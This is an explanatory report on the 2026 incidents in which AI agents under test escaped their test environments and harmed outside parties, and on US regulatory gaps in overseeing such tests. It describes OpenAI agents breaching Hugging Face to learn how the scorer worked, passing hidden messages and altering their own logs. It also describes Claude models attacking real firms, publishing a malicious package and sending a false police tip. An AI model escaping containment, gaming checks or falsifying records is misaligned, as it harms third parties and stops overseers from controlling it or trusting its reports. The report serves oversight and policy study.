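# How overlapping agency jurisdiction creates gaps in the oversight of AI field testing

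## What a field test of an AI agent is, and what it means for a regulator to be responsible

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions by itself, such as browsing, running code or sending messages, to complete a task. For example, instead of just answering a question about flights as a chatbot would, an agent can open the airline's website, fill in the passenger's details and buy the ticket. NIST, the US government's standards institute, describes agents that work on their own for hours, write and debug code, manage email and calendars, and shop. Developers try out their agents before release, and some of these trials reach websites, companies and people unconnected to the developer. A field test is any trial in which an agent can affect systems or people outside the developer's control, whether or not anyone intended this.

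Many public bodies have some authority over field tests. A test that goes wrong may involve a computer break-in, a leak of personal data or an unauthorised payment, and most countries have a public body that deals with each of those. It is much harder to identify the body whose job was to monitor the test itself.

### Why developers test agents on real systems

Nobody fully knows what a new model can do before it is released. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tests early because it needs to know a model's abilities to design safeguards for it. Testers often switch off existing safeguards because a filter that blocks hacking requests also hides how good the model is at hacking.

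Most testing happens in a test environment, a set of computers and networks that the tester tries to seal off from the outside world. Engineers often call this a sandbox. (Regulators use the word for something else. A regulatory sandbox is a legal scheme in which a regulator lets firms try a product under supervision, sometimes under relaxed rules.)

Experiments are easier to control and repeat in a sealed environment. Researchers built their own shopping, streaming and news sites for *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025), a study of how manipulative web design affects agents, because live sites vary too much for anyone to repeat an experiment on them. They didn't clone real sites because they would have had to reverse-engineer them before changing anything. Researchers can also observe more on sites they control. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), a study of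 how AI search services treat web pages, ran its main tests on two of the researchers' own sites, where they could alter a page and read every request in the log. On other people's sites they could see only the AI's answer, and they could check just two of their findings that way.

But a copy leaves out much of what makes the web difficult. Real sites change without warning, reject badly completed forms, require logins and try to keep bots out. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 153 everyday errands, such as booking appointments and applying for jobs, on 144 live platforms. The best of the eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3% of the errands, far below its reported results on older benchmarks that use controlled copies. Those scores date from the spring of 2026, and newer models may well do better. The gap between copies and live sites matters because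 a developer who tests only on copies can badly misjudge what an agent will do for a customer.

ClawBench is a field test, though Zhang and colleagues took care to keep their agents from placing real orders. For each errand, a person first went through the whole process and marked the one web request that would complete the purchase or submit the application. Software then watched the agent's traffic and blocked that request before it reached the site. Everything earlier (searches, logins, form-filling) went through as normal. The block worked on all 153 errands when people carried them out along the intended route. It would not have stopped an agent that strayed and submitted some other form, and the team acknowledges that the method gives no general guarantee. The team also left out errands whose effects it could not stop at a single point.

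Tests of hacking ability pose the same dilemma more sharply. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, gave agents open internet access because a capable human attacker would have it. Anthropic has called for a broader discussion of how to weigh that realism against the risk. It has chosen caution for its own internal evaluations, at least for now. The company cut off live web access after Claude submitted real forms on real sites, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

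### Three kinds of field test

Some field tests are planned, and the people they affect have agreed to take part. Anthropic's *Project Deal* was a one-week marketplace in which agents bought and sold real goods for real money on behalf of employees in the company's San Francisco office. NDTV reports that 69 employees took part in December 2025, each with $100 to spend, and that Claude first interviewed them about what they wanted to trade and how their agent should negotiate. Consent was especially easy to obtain because the developer could ask its own staff.

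In other field tests, the tester plans the test but the people the agents contact don't know about it. The AI Village, a project of the non-profit Sage, gives agents from several developers their own computers, internet access and open-ended goals. Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that its Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks. Most of the emails contained false statements, but only a few dozen reached a person because the agents had made up most of the addresses. Willison, a software developer, traced an unwanted thank-you message sent to the programmer Rob Pike back to the project, and calls it spam. The project has since told its agents not to send unsolicited email.

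AISI's test, in which agents targeted real people and organisations in July 2026, also counts as a field test, though less clearly, because AISI planned the internet access but did not foresee the contact. Still, the people the agents approached had not agreed to be involved.

The remaining kind is accidental, where the sponsor wrongly thinks the environment is sealed. In July 2026, Anthropic found that an outside partner's test environment had live internet access by mistake, and that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during what their instructions described as a simulation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a search of recent internal tests found various configuration errors that models had used, but none led to a compromise of outside systems.

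Whether a test counts as a field test depends on what the agent *can* reach. A test with an open network connection is therefore a field test from the start, even if the agent never uses the connection and nobody finds out about it. A developer can give a regulator advance notice of a planned field test, with or without the consent of the people it will affect, but not of an accidental one. Rules for accidental field tests could instead set standards for every sealed environment or require a report as soon as someone discovers a leak.

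### Sponsor, evaluator and affected third party

The test sponsor is the organisation that decides to run a test and whose model is being tested, usually the developer. The evaluator is an outside organisation that builds, runs or reviews tests for the sponsor. Anthropic uses evaluators because they offer a wider range of environments than it could build alone and give an independent assessment. An affected third party is a person or organisation affected by a test without having agreed to take part.

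In the accidental case above, Anthropic was the sponsor, the security company Irregular was the evaluator, and the three organisations were the affected third parties. The roles are not always this clear. Sage decided to run the AI Village, but the models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. AISI, a government body, acted as evaluator when it designed and ran its own test on companies' models, which raises the question of which other part of the government should supervise it.

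Affected third parties tend to know the least. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations that its models had broken into, and neither had noticed. An authority that opens a file only after a victim complains would have received no complaint from either. The sponsor and the evaluator hold the transcripts and network logs, so almost all oversight depends on what they must disclose and when.

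### Where a regulator's authority comes from

A public agency can do only what the law requires or allows it to do, which is called its mandate. A legislature passes a statute that creates the agency or gives a new task to an existing one. The statute defines what the agency oversees and which tools it can use, such as inspections, licences or fines. It often leaves the details to rules that the agency writes.

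A statute can require an agency to act or only allow it to. If, under a statute, an inspectorate *shall* examine every new lift before it opens, it has a duty, and an official who skips a lift breaks the law. If it *may* examine lifts, it has a power. It can then examine none all year without breaking the law, and people who think it should have acted have little recourse. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts should normally presume that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce.

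A voluntary arrangement is weaker than either, because it depends on the firm's willingness to take part. One example is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes it as the US government's primary point of contact for companies that want to arrange testing and joint research on commercial AI. In January 2026 CAISI asked the public for information on how to develop and deploy agents securely, but a developer can ignore such a request without breaking any rule. Voluntary arrangements often bring a government closer to the technical work than its inspectors would get, but they do not make anyone answerable for a test that nobody reported.

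To be fully responsible for field tests, a regulator must have a duty to act and a mandate that covers the testing itself, and its oversight must begin early enough for action to help. People should also be able to ask that agency, by name, why it did or did not step in.

Legislatures rarely write mandates with AI tests in mind. They define them by a type of firm, a product, an activity, a harm or a place, and a single test can involve all five. Suppose a Californian developer tests a shopping agent, which orders prescription medicine from a pharmacy in Ohio with a stranger's stored bank card. A banking supervisor oversees the card's issuer because it is a bank, but has no such authority over the developer. The Food and Drug Administration regulates the medicine, which is a product. Because the pharmacy is in Ohio, that state's pharmacy board licenses the activity of dispensing. The Federal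 Trade Commission can pursue unfair or deceptive practices by most kinds of company, and its test for unfairness starts from the harm to consumers.

Location also matters because Ohio and California each have their own laws and enforcers. California's laws include the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which covers the most advanced AI models. A mandate limited to one state can still have effects elsewhere. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing the act matter for AI governance across the United States and abroad.

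So five or more authorities have a claim to some part of this order, and none of their claims depends on someone testing an agent. Mandates overlap when two or more agencies have authority over the same activity. Overlap can help, because a second inspector may catch what the first one missed, but it becomes a problem when it hides a gap.

### Four kinds of gap

A gap exists when no agency has authority over a risk, or when agencies have authority but none of them acts. The four kinds of gap below need different fixes. A new law, for instance, does little about a risk that three agencies could already have addressed. The example under each kind is invented.

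1. No agency has a mandate. An agent on trial fills a volunteer-run local history website with plausible falsehoods, and no law puts any public body in charge of that sort of damage.

2. Several agencies have a mandate and none acts. An agent copies patient records from a clinic during a test, and the health regulator, the privacy regulator and the police each leave the case to the others.

3. The mandate covers the firm but not its risky activity. A financial regulator can inspect a payment company's accounts whenever it likes, but it has no authority over the agent that the company is trying out on its suppliers' ordering systems.

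4. The mandate exists, but its trigger comes too late or too high. A law obliges developers to report any test that does more than a million dollars of damage to a single victim, and an agent does twenty thousand dollars of damage to each of a hundred small firms.

A trigger is the event or threshold that activates a legal duty or power, such as a sale, an injury or a set amount of damage. Sale or public release is the trigger in many product laws, which works for products like toasters but poorly for an agent that can do harm while it is still being tested. Toh (2026) similarly argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards for advanced models in general have to cover risky uses out of public view as well as public releases.

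Even when a law covers testing, its damage threshold can leave incidents unreported. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. According to the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, the frontier AI laws of California, Illinois and New York would not have required a report of that breach.

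## The 2026 test incidents, and who was responsible for the test environment

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and datasets, which noticed the attack before OpenAI did. OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype it never meant to release, on ExploitGym, a set of exercises that measures how well a model can find and use security flaws. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards, and the agents were not supposed to reach the open internet. But they could fetch software packages through a server on OpenAI's network, and from 8 July they used a previously unknown flaw in that server to get out. OpenAI's technical report dates the break-in to 11–13 July.

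Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity, and announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged strange activity on its internal network, which at first seemed unrelated to Hugging Face. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face about them on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the attack on its systems, so the companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

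An alert about separate activity, in which agents were breaking into OpenAI's own systems, led OpenAI to the answer. If the agents had left those systems alone, or if Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, the link might have taken much longer to find.

OpenAI also had earlier warnings. In May an internal team saw an agent using the package server to exchange messages with other agents, and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised the responders that they did not need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the package server. The company took the server offline, closed the routes it knew about and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. By 8 July agents were on the internet again. OpenAI reports that its incident-response leaders did not yet understand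 how much the agents were communicating.

OpenAI sponsored and ran this test, so the test environment was clearly OpenAI's. But other private parties controlled parts of the agents' route. JFrog made the package server's software. The agents got into Hugging Face by combining credentials that its users had left exposed online with flaws in its own systems. They also used one account on each of four other services, two of them to relay or store material for the attack. None of these parties could have known that a test was running.

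### Anthropic, Irregular and the open connection

On 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began reviewing its records of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. It stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had identified six runs behind the three break-ins described earlier. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic notified the unsuspecting organisations and its evaluator, Irregular, on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July.

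In each run, Claude's exercise was to find a piece of secret information on another machine. Four of the six runs hit the same company. Irregular had given the exercise's fictional target a name that matched a real web address, and when Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional company, it attacked the real one. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised that the company was real and carried on.

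In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the last run, an internal research model broke into a company's web application but stopped after concluding that the target was real. Anthropic's total of three organisations excludes the owners of the other 14 systems that ran the package, so the number of affected third parties depends on whether those owners are counted.

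Irregular built the test environment and chose the fictional company. Anthropic supplied the prompt, which told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. That was false, and Anthropic attributes the error to a "misunderstanding" between the two companies. Its account leaves out what each company had agreed to check. Neither company knew the connection was open, although either could have found out by testing every route to the internet beforehand or by watching the logs during the runs. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were its alone, but that doesn't establish who was at fault.

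A month later, Anthropic gave more detail about its own part, saying it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It had spent the spring hardening its internal systems, but that work missed evaluations, especially outside ones. For most tests, it reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. So the sponsor was watching its own network much more closely than the one its evaluator ran.

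The first review also missed a case. In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside investigator, Anthropic found a batch that its search had overlooked. The batch included a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 during another evaluation built by Irregular. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the model accidentally disabled its assigned target and tried to abandon the exercise, but a fault in the setup prevented this. It then entered a third party's system, gained administrator access and read one person's private information, stopping only when its computing budget ran out.

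Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reports that the search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Few organisations could run a search this large, and even Anthropic took at least six months to learn of the January break-in. A rule requiring companies to report incidents once they know of them would not have led to a report during that time.

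### False tips, government websites and less documented cases

Several other incidents came out between August and October. On 4 August AISI reported the test described earlier, which involved Claude Mythos 5. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the* (2026) mentions a Meta model that hacked a real company during a safety test. It also reports that researchers found OpenAI's agents had used at least ten websites the company had not disclosed. That finding came in the same week OpenAI asked Congress to require prompt written notice whenever a model gets around security controls.

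On 9 October Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described a milder group of cases. Claude had run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites and accessed data that its owners had restricted with a token or a fee. It had also used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It judges that the real-world effects were minimal. It withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request.

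In one of the 2026 incidents, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website for unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a killing. Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), the tip was marked as spam and never reached the police, who did not know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October.

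That was 81 days after the submission. Without knowing when Anthropic found the tip, outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay came from slow detection and how much from slow notification. The difference matters for any rule because a reporting deadline can shorten only the time between discovery and notification, while shortening the time before discovery requires monitoring.

Days in the table below are counted from the first break-in or submission. "Unknown" means that neither the companies' accounts nor the press reports include the date or name.

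| Incident | Sponsor | Evaluator | Affected party | Detected by | Days until affected party told | Days until an authority told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | OpenAI | None; run internally | Hugging Face; holders of four accounts elsewhere | Hugging Face | 9 for Hugging Face; unknown for the others | Unknown; public after 10 |
| Real company with a fictional target's name (Opus 4.7) | Anthropic | Irregular | Unnamed company | Anthropic | Unknown; notice sent 27 July | Unknown; public on 30 July |
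| Booby-trapped package (Mythos 5) | Anthropic | Irregular | Security company; owners of 14 other systems | Anthropic; PyPI had removed the package automatically | Unknown; notice to the security company sent 27 July | Unknown; public on 30 July |
| Web application (research model) | Anthropic | Irregular | Unnamed company | Anthropic | Unknown; notice sent 27 July | Unknown; public on 30 July |
| January break-in (Opus 4.6) | Anthropic | Irregular | Unnamed third party | Anthropic, in August | Roughly 180 to 250 | Unknown; public on 9 September |
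| AISI's test, July | Split: AISI chose the test, Anthropic made the model | AISI | People and organisations online | Unknown | Unknown | AISI is itself a public body |
| Meta's safety test | Meta | Unknown | A real company | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Philadelphia tip, 18 July | Anthropic | None named | Philadelphia police | Anthropic | 81 | 81 (the same police) |
| Other cases in the 9 October report | Anthropic | None named | Unnamed organisations, some of them public agencies | Anthropic | Unknown | Unknown; White House briefed by 9 October |

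The last column is nearly empty. The companies give exact dates for their dealings with each other and with the public, but hardly any for when they told an authority, though they may have told some privately. Only two rows clearly show an authority learning of an incident from the company. In both, public bodies were among those affected, and the authorities told were the White House and a city police department, neither of which supervises AI tests.

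### How the companies explained the incidents

Both companies' first explanations turned out to be incomplete. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described agents so fixed on solving ExploitGym that they broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers. Outside researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research later found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The researchers concluded that the agents could already produce an answer for any exercise but lacked a way to get the scorer to accept it as honestly earned. About 700 agents took part, and some altered the records of their own actions.

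OpenAI's technical report attributes the breach to a combination of unexpected coordination between agents, unknown flaws in supporting software and indirect routes through the network. According to the report, the agents behaved worst when they had a lot of time to work on exercises that may have been impossible.

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developers intend. The company said Claude had believed what it was told and so mistook real systems for simulated ones. In September it withdrew much of this explanation. It now thinks that Claude's reasoning was biased towards believing it was in a simulation, and that the models were reckless in pursuing their task. To test this, researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and changed the evidence it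 saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

The revision affects who should be held responsible for the incident. If the open connection had been the whole cause, most of the blame would fall on whoever configured the network. If the model also tends to explain away signs that it is harming strangers, the developer shares the responsibility even when an outside evaluator runs everything. The Next Web calls the four cases a problem in the evaluation supply chain, since one partner built all four environments. That is right about where containment failed, and Anthropic itself believes that none of the incidents would have happened in a properly isolated environment. But the open connection would have done far less harm if the model had stopped at the first real system it reached.

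### What they changed

OpenAI shut down the research prototype, blocked ExploitGym across the company and cut the network access of its test environments. It also extended the monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and evaluation runs. The system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. It pages them at any hour for the most severe alerts, and they are expected to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

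In June, an alert fired and responders traced it to the right test, but the test went on, so better detection would not have been enough. OpenAI's new protocol is more relevant to this failure because it covers how to decide which teams must respond and who may stop a run, isolate a system or notify the people affected. The company's decision to write these rules afterwards suggests that they had been unclear before. Security staff, researchers and managers all had some responsibility for the test environment, but the company had not settled clearly enough who had to act on such a warning.

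Anthropic built a monitor that blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models until it had new terms for the evaluators. Every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards must now commit to a set of practices. The environment has no internet access by default, and the evaluator checks this before each evaluation. The evaluator also has the model try to break out under close supervision, and confirms that the exercise can be solved, because agents with an impossible task tend to look for other ways to finish it. Prompts must state boundaries as instructions ("do not access the internet") and not as facts about the environment, which may be wrong. The evaluator monitors the model's reasoning and network traffic, and ends the exercise if the model goes out of bounds.

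These terms fix much of what went wrong between Anthropic and Irregular, because they give one party a specific responsibility before the test starts. But they are still private commitments to the sponsor. The organisations that an agent might reach are not parties to them, and Anthropic can change the terms or grant exceptions. It already allows tests that need internet access, provided that it and the evaluator can reliably detect and stop a model that goes outside the test's limits.

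### What outside reviewers could examine

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The two groups received about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the models' unedited reasoning, and spoke to staff. Their 91-page analysis came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report. METR called the arrangement an excellent precedent for independent investigation. The finding about the scorer shows how much outsiders can add when they see the raw records.

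But the review period left out a good deal. It began on the day the cyber tests resumed, ten days after staff had let one run continue despite an alert, and ended six days before the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents. The assignment was also narrow, since OpenAI had commissioned an assessment of how the models behaved. The reviewers could therefore explain why hundreds of agents joined the attack, but not why people at OpenAI failed to stop it. OpenAI is still the main source on that question. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's findings, but OpenAI had retained the firm to assist its own lawyers.

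Anthropic's September agreement with METR went further, allowing METR to see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and employees to share confidential information with its investigators. The agreement covers all four break-ins and runs for eight weeks, with an extension if both sides agree. Preparing the transcripts for METR brought the January case to light before the investigation had properly begun.

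Both reviews started after the harm, on terms the sponsor had negotiated. Later in the autumn, the two companies agreed to let outside assessors work inside them on an ongoing basis. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR employees would have access much like its own staff's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) set out agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

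An assessor already inside the company can notice a warning like the one of 27 June while a test is still running. Anthropic compares its embedded METR staff to the examiners that banking supervisors station inside large banks. Both have inside access, but a bank examiner works for a public agency that can order the bank to change its conduct. An embedded assessor is there because the company agreed to it, and can mainly report what it finds.

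## Which American authorities could act on the 2026 incidents

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. An authority that wanted to act on the Hugging Face breach had to rely on a state reporting law, a hacking statute from 1986, or a general power over trade or security. Each applies under different conditions, and the breach did not fit any of them well.

### What developers must report to a state

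California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same template but do not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). So in July 2026 only California had a law of this kind in force.

All three laws require developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that the three definitions are identical. Both work on AI law, Arnold at the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI). An incident counts if it falls into one of four categories:

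1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

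*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

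OpenAI's agents did two of those three things when they attacked another company with nobody directing them and evaded their developer's control. California's legislators had described this kind of conduct quite accurately a year earlier, but they made it reportable only if it caused far more harm than the breach did.

### Testing the breach against the definition

Since nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below a billion dollars, only the category about deception could apply. Arnold and Llerena examine each of its elements.

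They thought the agents might have used deceptive techniques, but the public accounts available in July did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, METR reported that agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. This evidence makes it much easier to argue that the agents were deceptive.

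The breach also had to happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, this excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the exclusion in the act is worded more narrowly. As far as Arnold and Llerena know, nobody built ExploitGym to see whether agents would deceive their developer or attack a real company, so they conclude that the breach arguably meets this requirement.

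The hardest element to establish is materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena accept that greater skill at autonomous hacking raises the potential consequences of an agent's actions, but so do most improvements in AI. They consider a breach with limited financial harm and no injuries far from mass casualties. One could reply that hundreds of agents jointly attacking an outside company, some of them altering the records, are better evidence of danger than any test score. But the act provides no measure of "materially increased", and the developer makes the first judgement about whether to report.

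An incident must meet every element to be reportable. Arnold and Llerena object that this gets the order wrong, because a report is supposed to give the state a reason to investigate, and often nobody can tell whether a model deceived its developer, or what that implies about future risk, until someone has investigated.

### What California's emergency office did

Developers send their reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Its deputy director for homeland security, Jonathan Snow, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

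Snow gave his office's view sixteen days before METR and Redwood Research published their findings, which are the best evidence on deception. He may well have been right, because the agents' altered records don't establish whether there was a catastrophic risk. But SB 53 doesn't let his office inspect a developer or demand its files.

California would have learned little even from a mandatory report. The report must give the date, why the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to submit it. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, when it and Hugging Face compared credentials, the deadline would have been 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI's public announcement.

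Cal OES must review developers' reports of critical safety incidents. Members of the public can also submit reports through its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, but Cal OES can choose whether to review them. It would therefore not have to review a report sent this way by a company whose systems an AI agent had broken into.

The act also requires large developers to send Cal OES a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They must do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The state could in principle have learned about OpenAI's unreleased prototype from such a summary before the prototype got loose. But the duty covers only assessments that developers actually make. Arnold and Llerena warn more generally that requiring companies to report risk assessments, without setting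 minimum standards for them, gives companies a reason to skip or skimp on them.

New York and Illinois will require faster reporting than California. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) lists a 72-hour deadline in both states and penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. In Illinois, the 72 hours start when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. That gives developers less room to delay reporting while they investigate internally. Illinois will also require annual outside audits from 2028. But all three states define an incident identically, so if the breach were repeated in 2027, it would raise the same doubts in each of them.

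### Attempts to lower California's threshold

An earlier version of SB 53 might have covered the breach. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that late amendments added a requirement of death or bodily injury to the categories for stolen weights and loss of control. Without that requirement, the law could have covered a model that escaped its developer's control even if nobody was hurt.

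State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident too. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Wiener is running for Congress on his record, so he has an interest in this reading, and nobody can test it because the bill never took effect. The audits might still have given an outsider a chance to ask about containment before July.

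By 24 August, OpenAI had asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, according to Kuang (2026) in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*.

Only part of SB 53 is set up for regular updates, although his office says the act "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Every year, starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This requirement does not cover the definition of "critical safety incident". The recommendations go to the legislature, which would have to amend the act to adopt them. In November, Ziosi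 and colleagues still listed adequate reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to secure.

Some still support this kind of law after the episode. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026), which compares the three states, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. One can agree with that and still think the trigger is in the wrong place.

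### The California attorney general

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the OpenAI hack. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and the act does not bind him to Cal OES's reading of the threshold.

Bonta may not need to show that the threshold was met, because a large developer also breaks the law if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or fails to comply with its own published safety framework. That framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Bonta could therefore ask whether OpenAI followed its framework in late June, when staff let a test continue after a security alert.

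One weakness of this route is that the developer writes the framework, and a vague framework is hard to violate. A penalty of a million dollars per violation is small for a company of OpenAI's size. SB 53 also does little to help an investigator obtain documents. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, explains that governments cannot use the existing AI laws to demand information about anything short of a catastrophe. They have to use investigative powers from other laws or go to court.

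Bonta's investigation could cover OpenAI's handling of the incident. METR and Redwood had agreed not to examine that, but their agreement does not bind a state investigator.

### Why hacking law is hard to apply

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. The FBI investigates such cases and the Department of Justice prosecutes them. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* reports that Hugging Face alerted the FBI, and OpenAI says it also communicated with law enforcement. But prosecutors had filed no charges by 13 October, according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026).

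The obstacle to a charge under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is intent. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must be ready to prove that a defendant knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorised. OpenAI's staff told agents to attack practice targets and thought they had confined the agents. No one told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, who used to head the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge under the current statute (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

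Some lawyers look for intent in the agents themselves. The legal news site Above the Law argues that the models plainly meant to get into Hugging Face's systems and that the statute requires nothing more. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, made a similar point at a Senate hearing. He said the published accounts would read like an indictment containing a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee".

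Ohm's substitution is powerful because American companies can be criminally liable for what employees do in the course of their work. But an agent is not an employee, and by the time Ohm spoke, a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, had already made it harder to treat an agent like a defendant. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) explains that, under the ruling, a person does the "accessing", not the agent. A company therefore cannot blame its software, but prosecutors still have to find a person with the necessary intent.

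Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) suggest in *AI Gone Rogue* that prosecutors could get round the problem by using a part of the CFAA that covers recklessness. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI disregarded a known risk when it switched off a capable model's safeguards, told the model to exploit software flaws and left it some connection to the outside world. The three cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him.

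The provision's wording is a problem for their theory. It punishes someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and then recklessly causes damage, so the access must be intentional even though recklessness is enough for the damage. *Morris* does not fully resolve this problem, because Morris deliberately released his program onto a network of other people's machines, while OpenAI meant to keep its agents off the internet.

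Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, told Johnson that only the company behind the first incident could say it didn't know its agents might do this. He thinks a repeat after the second or third incident is at least "knowing".

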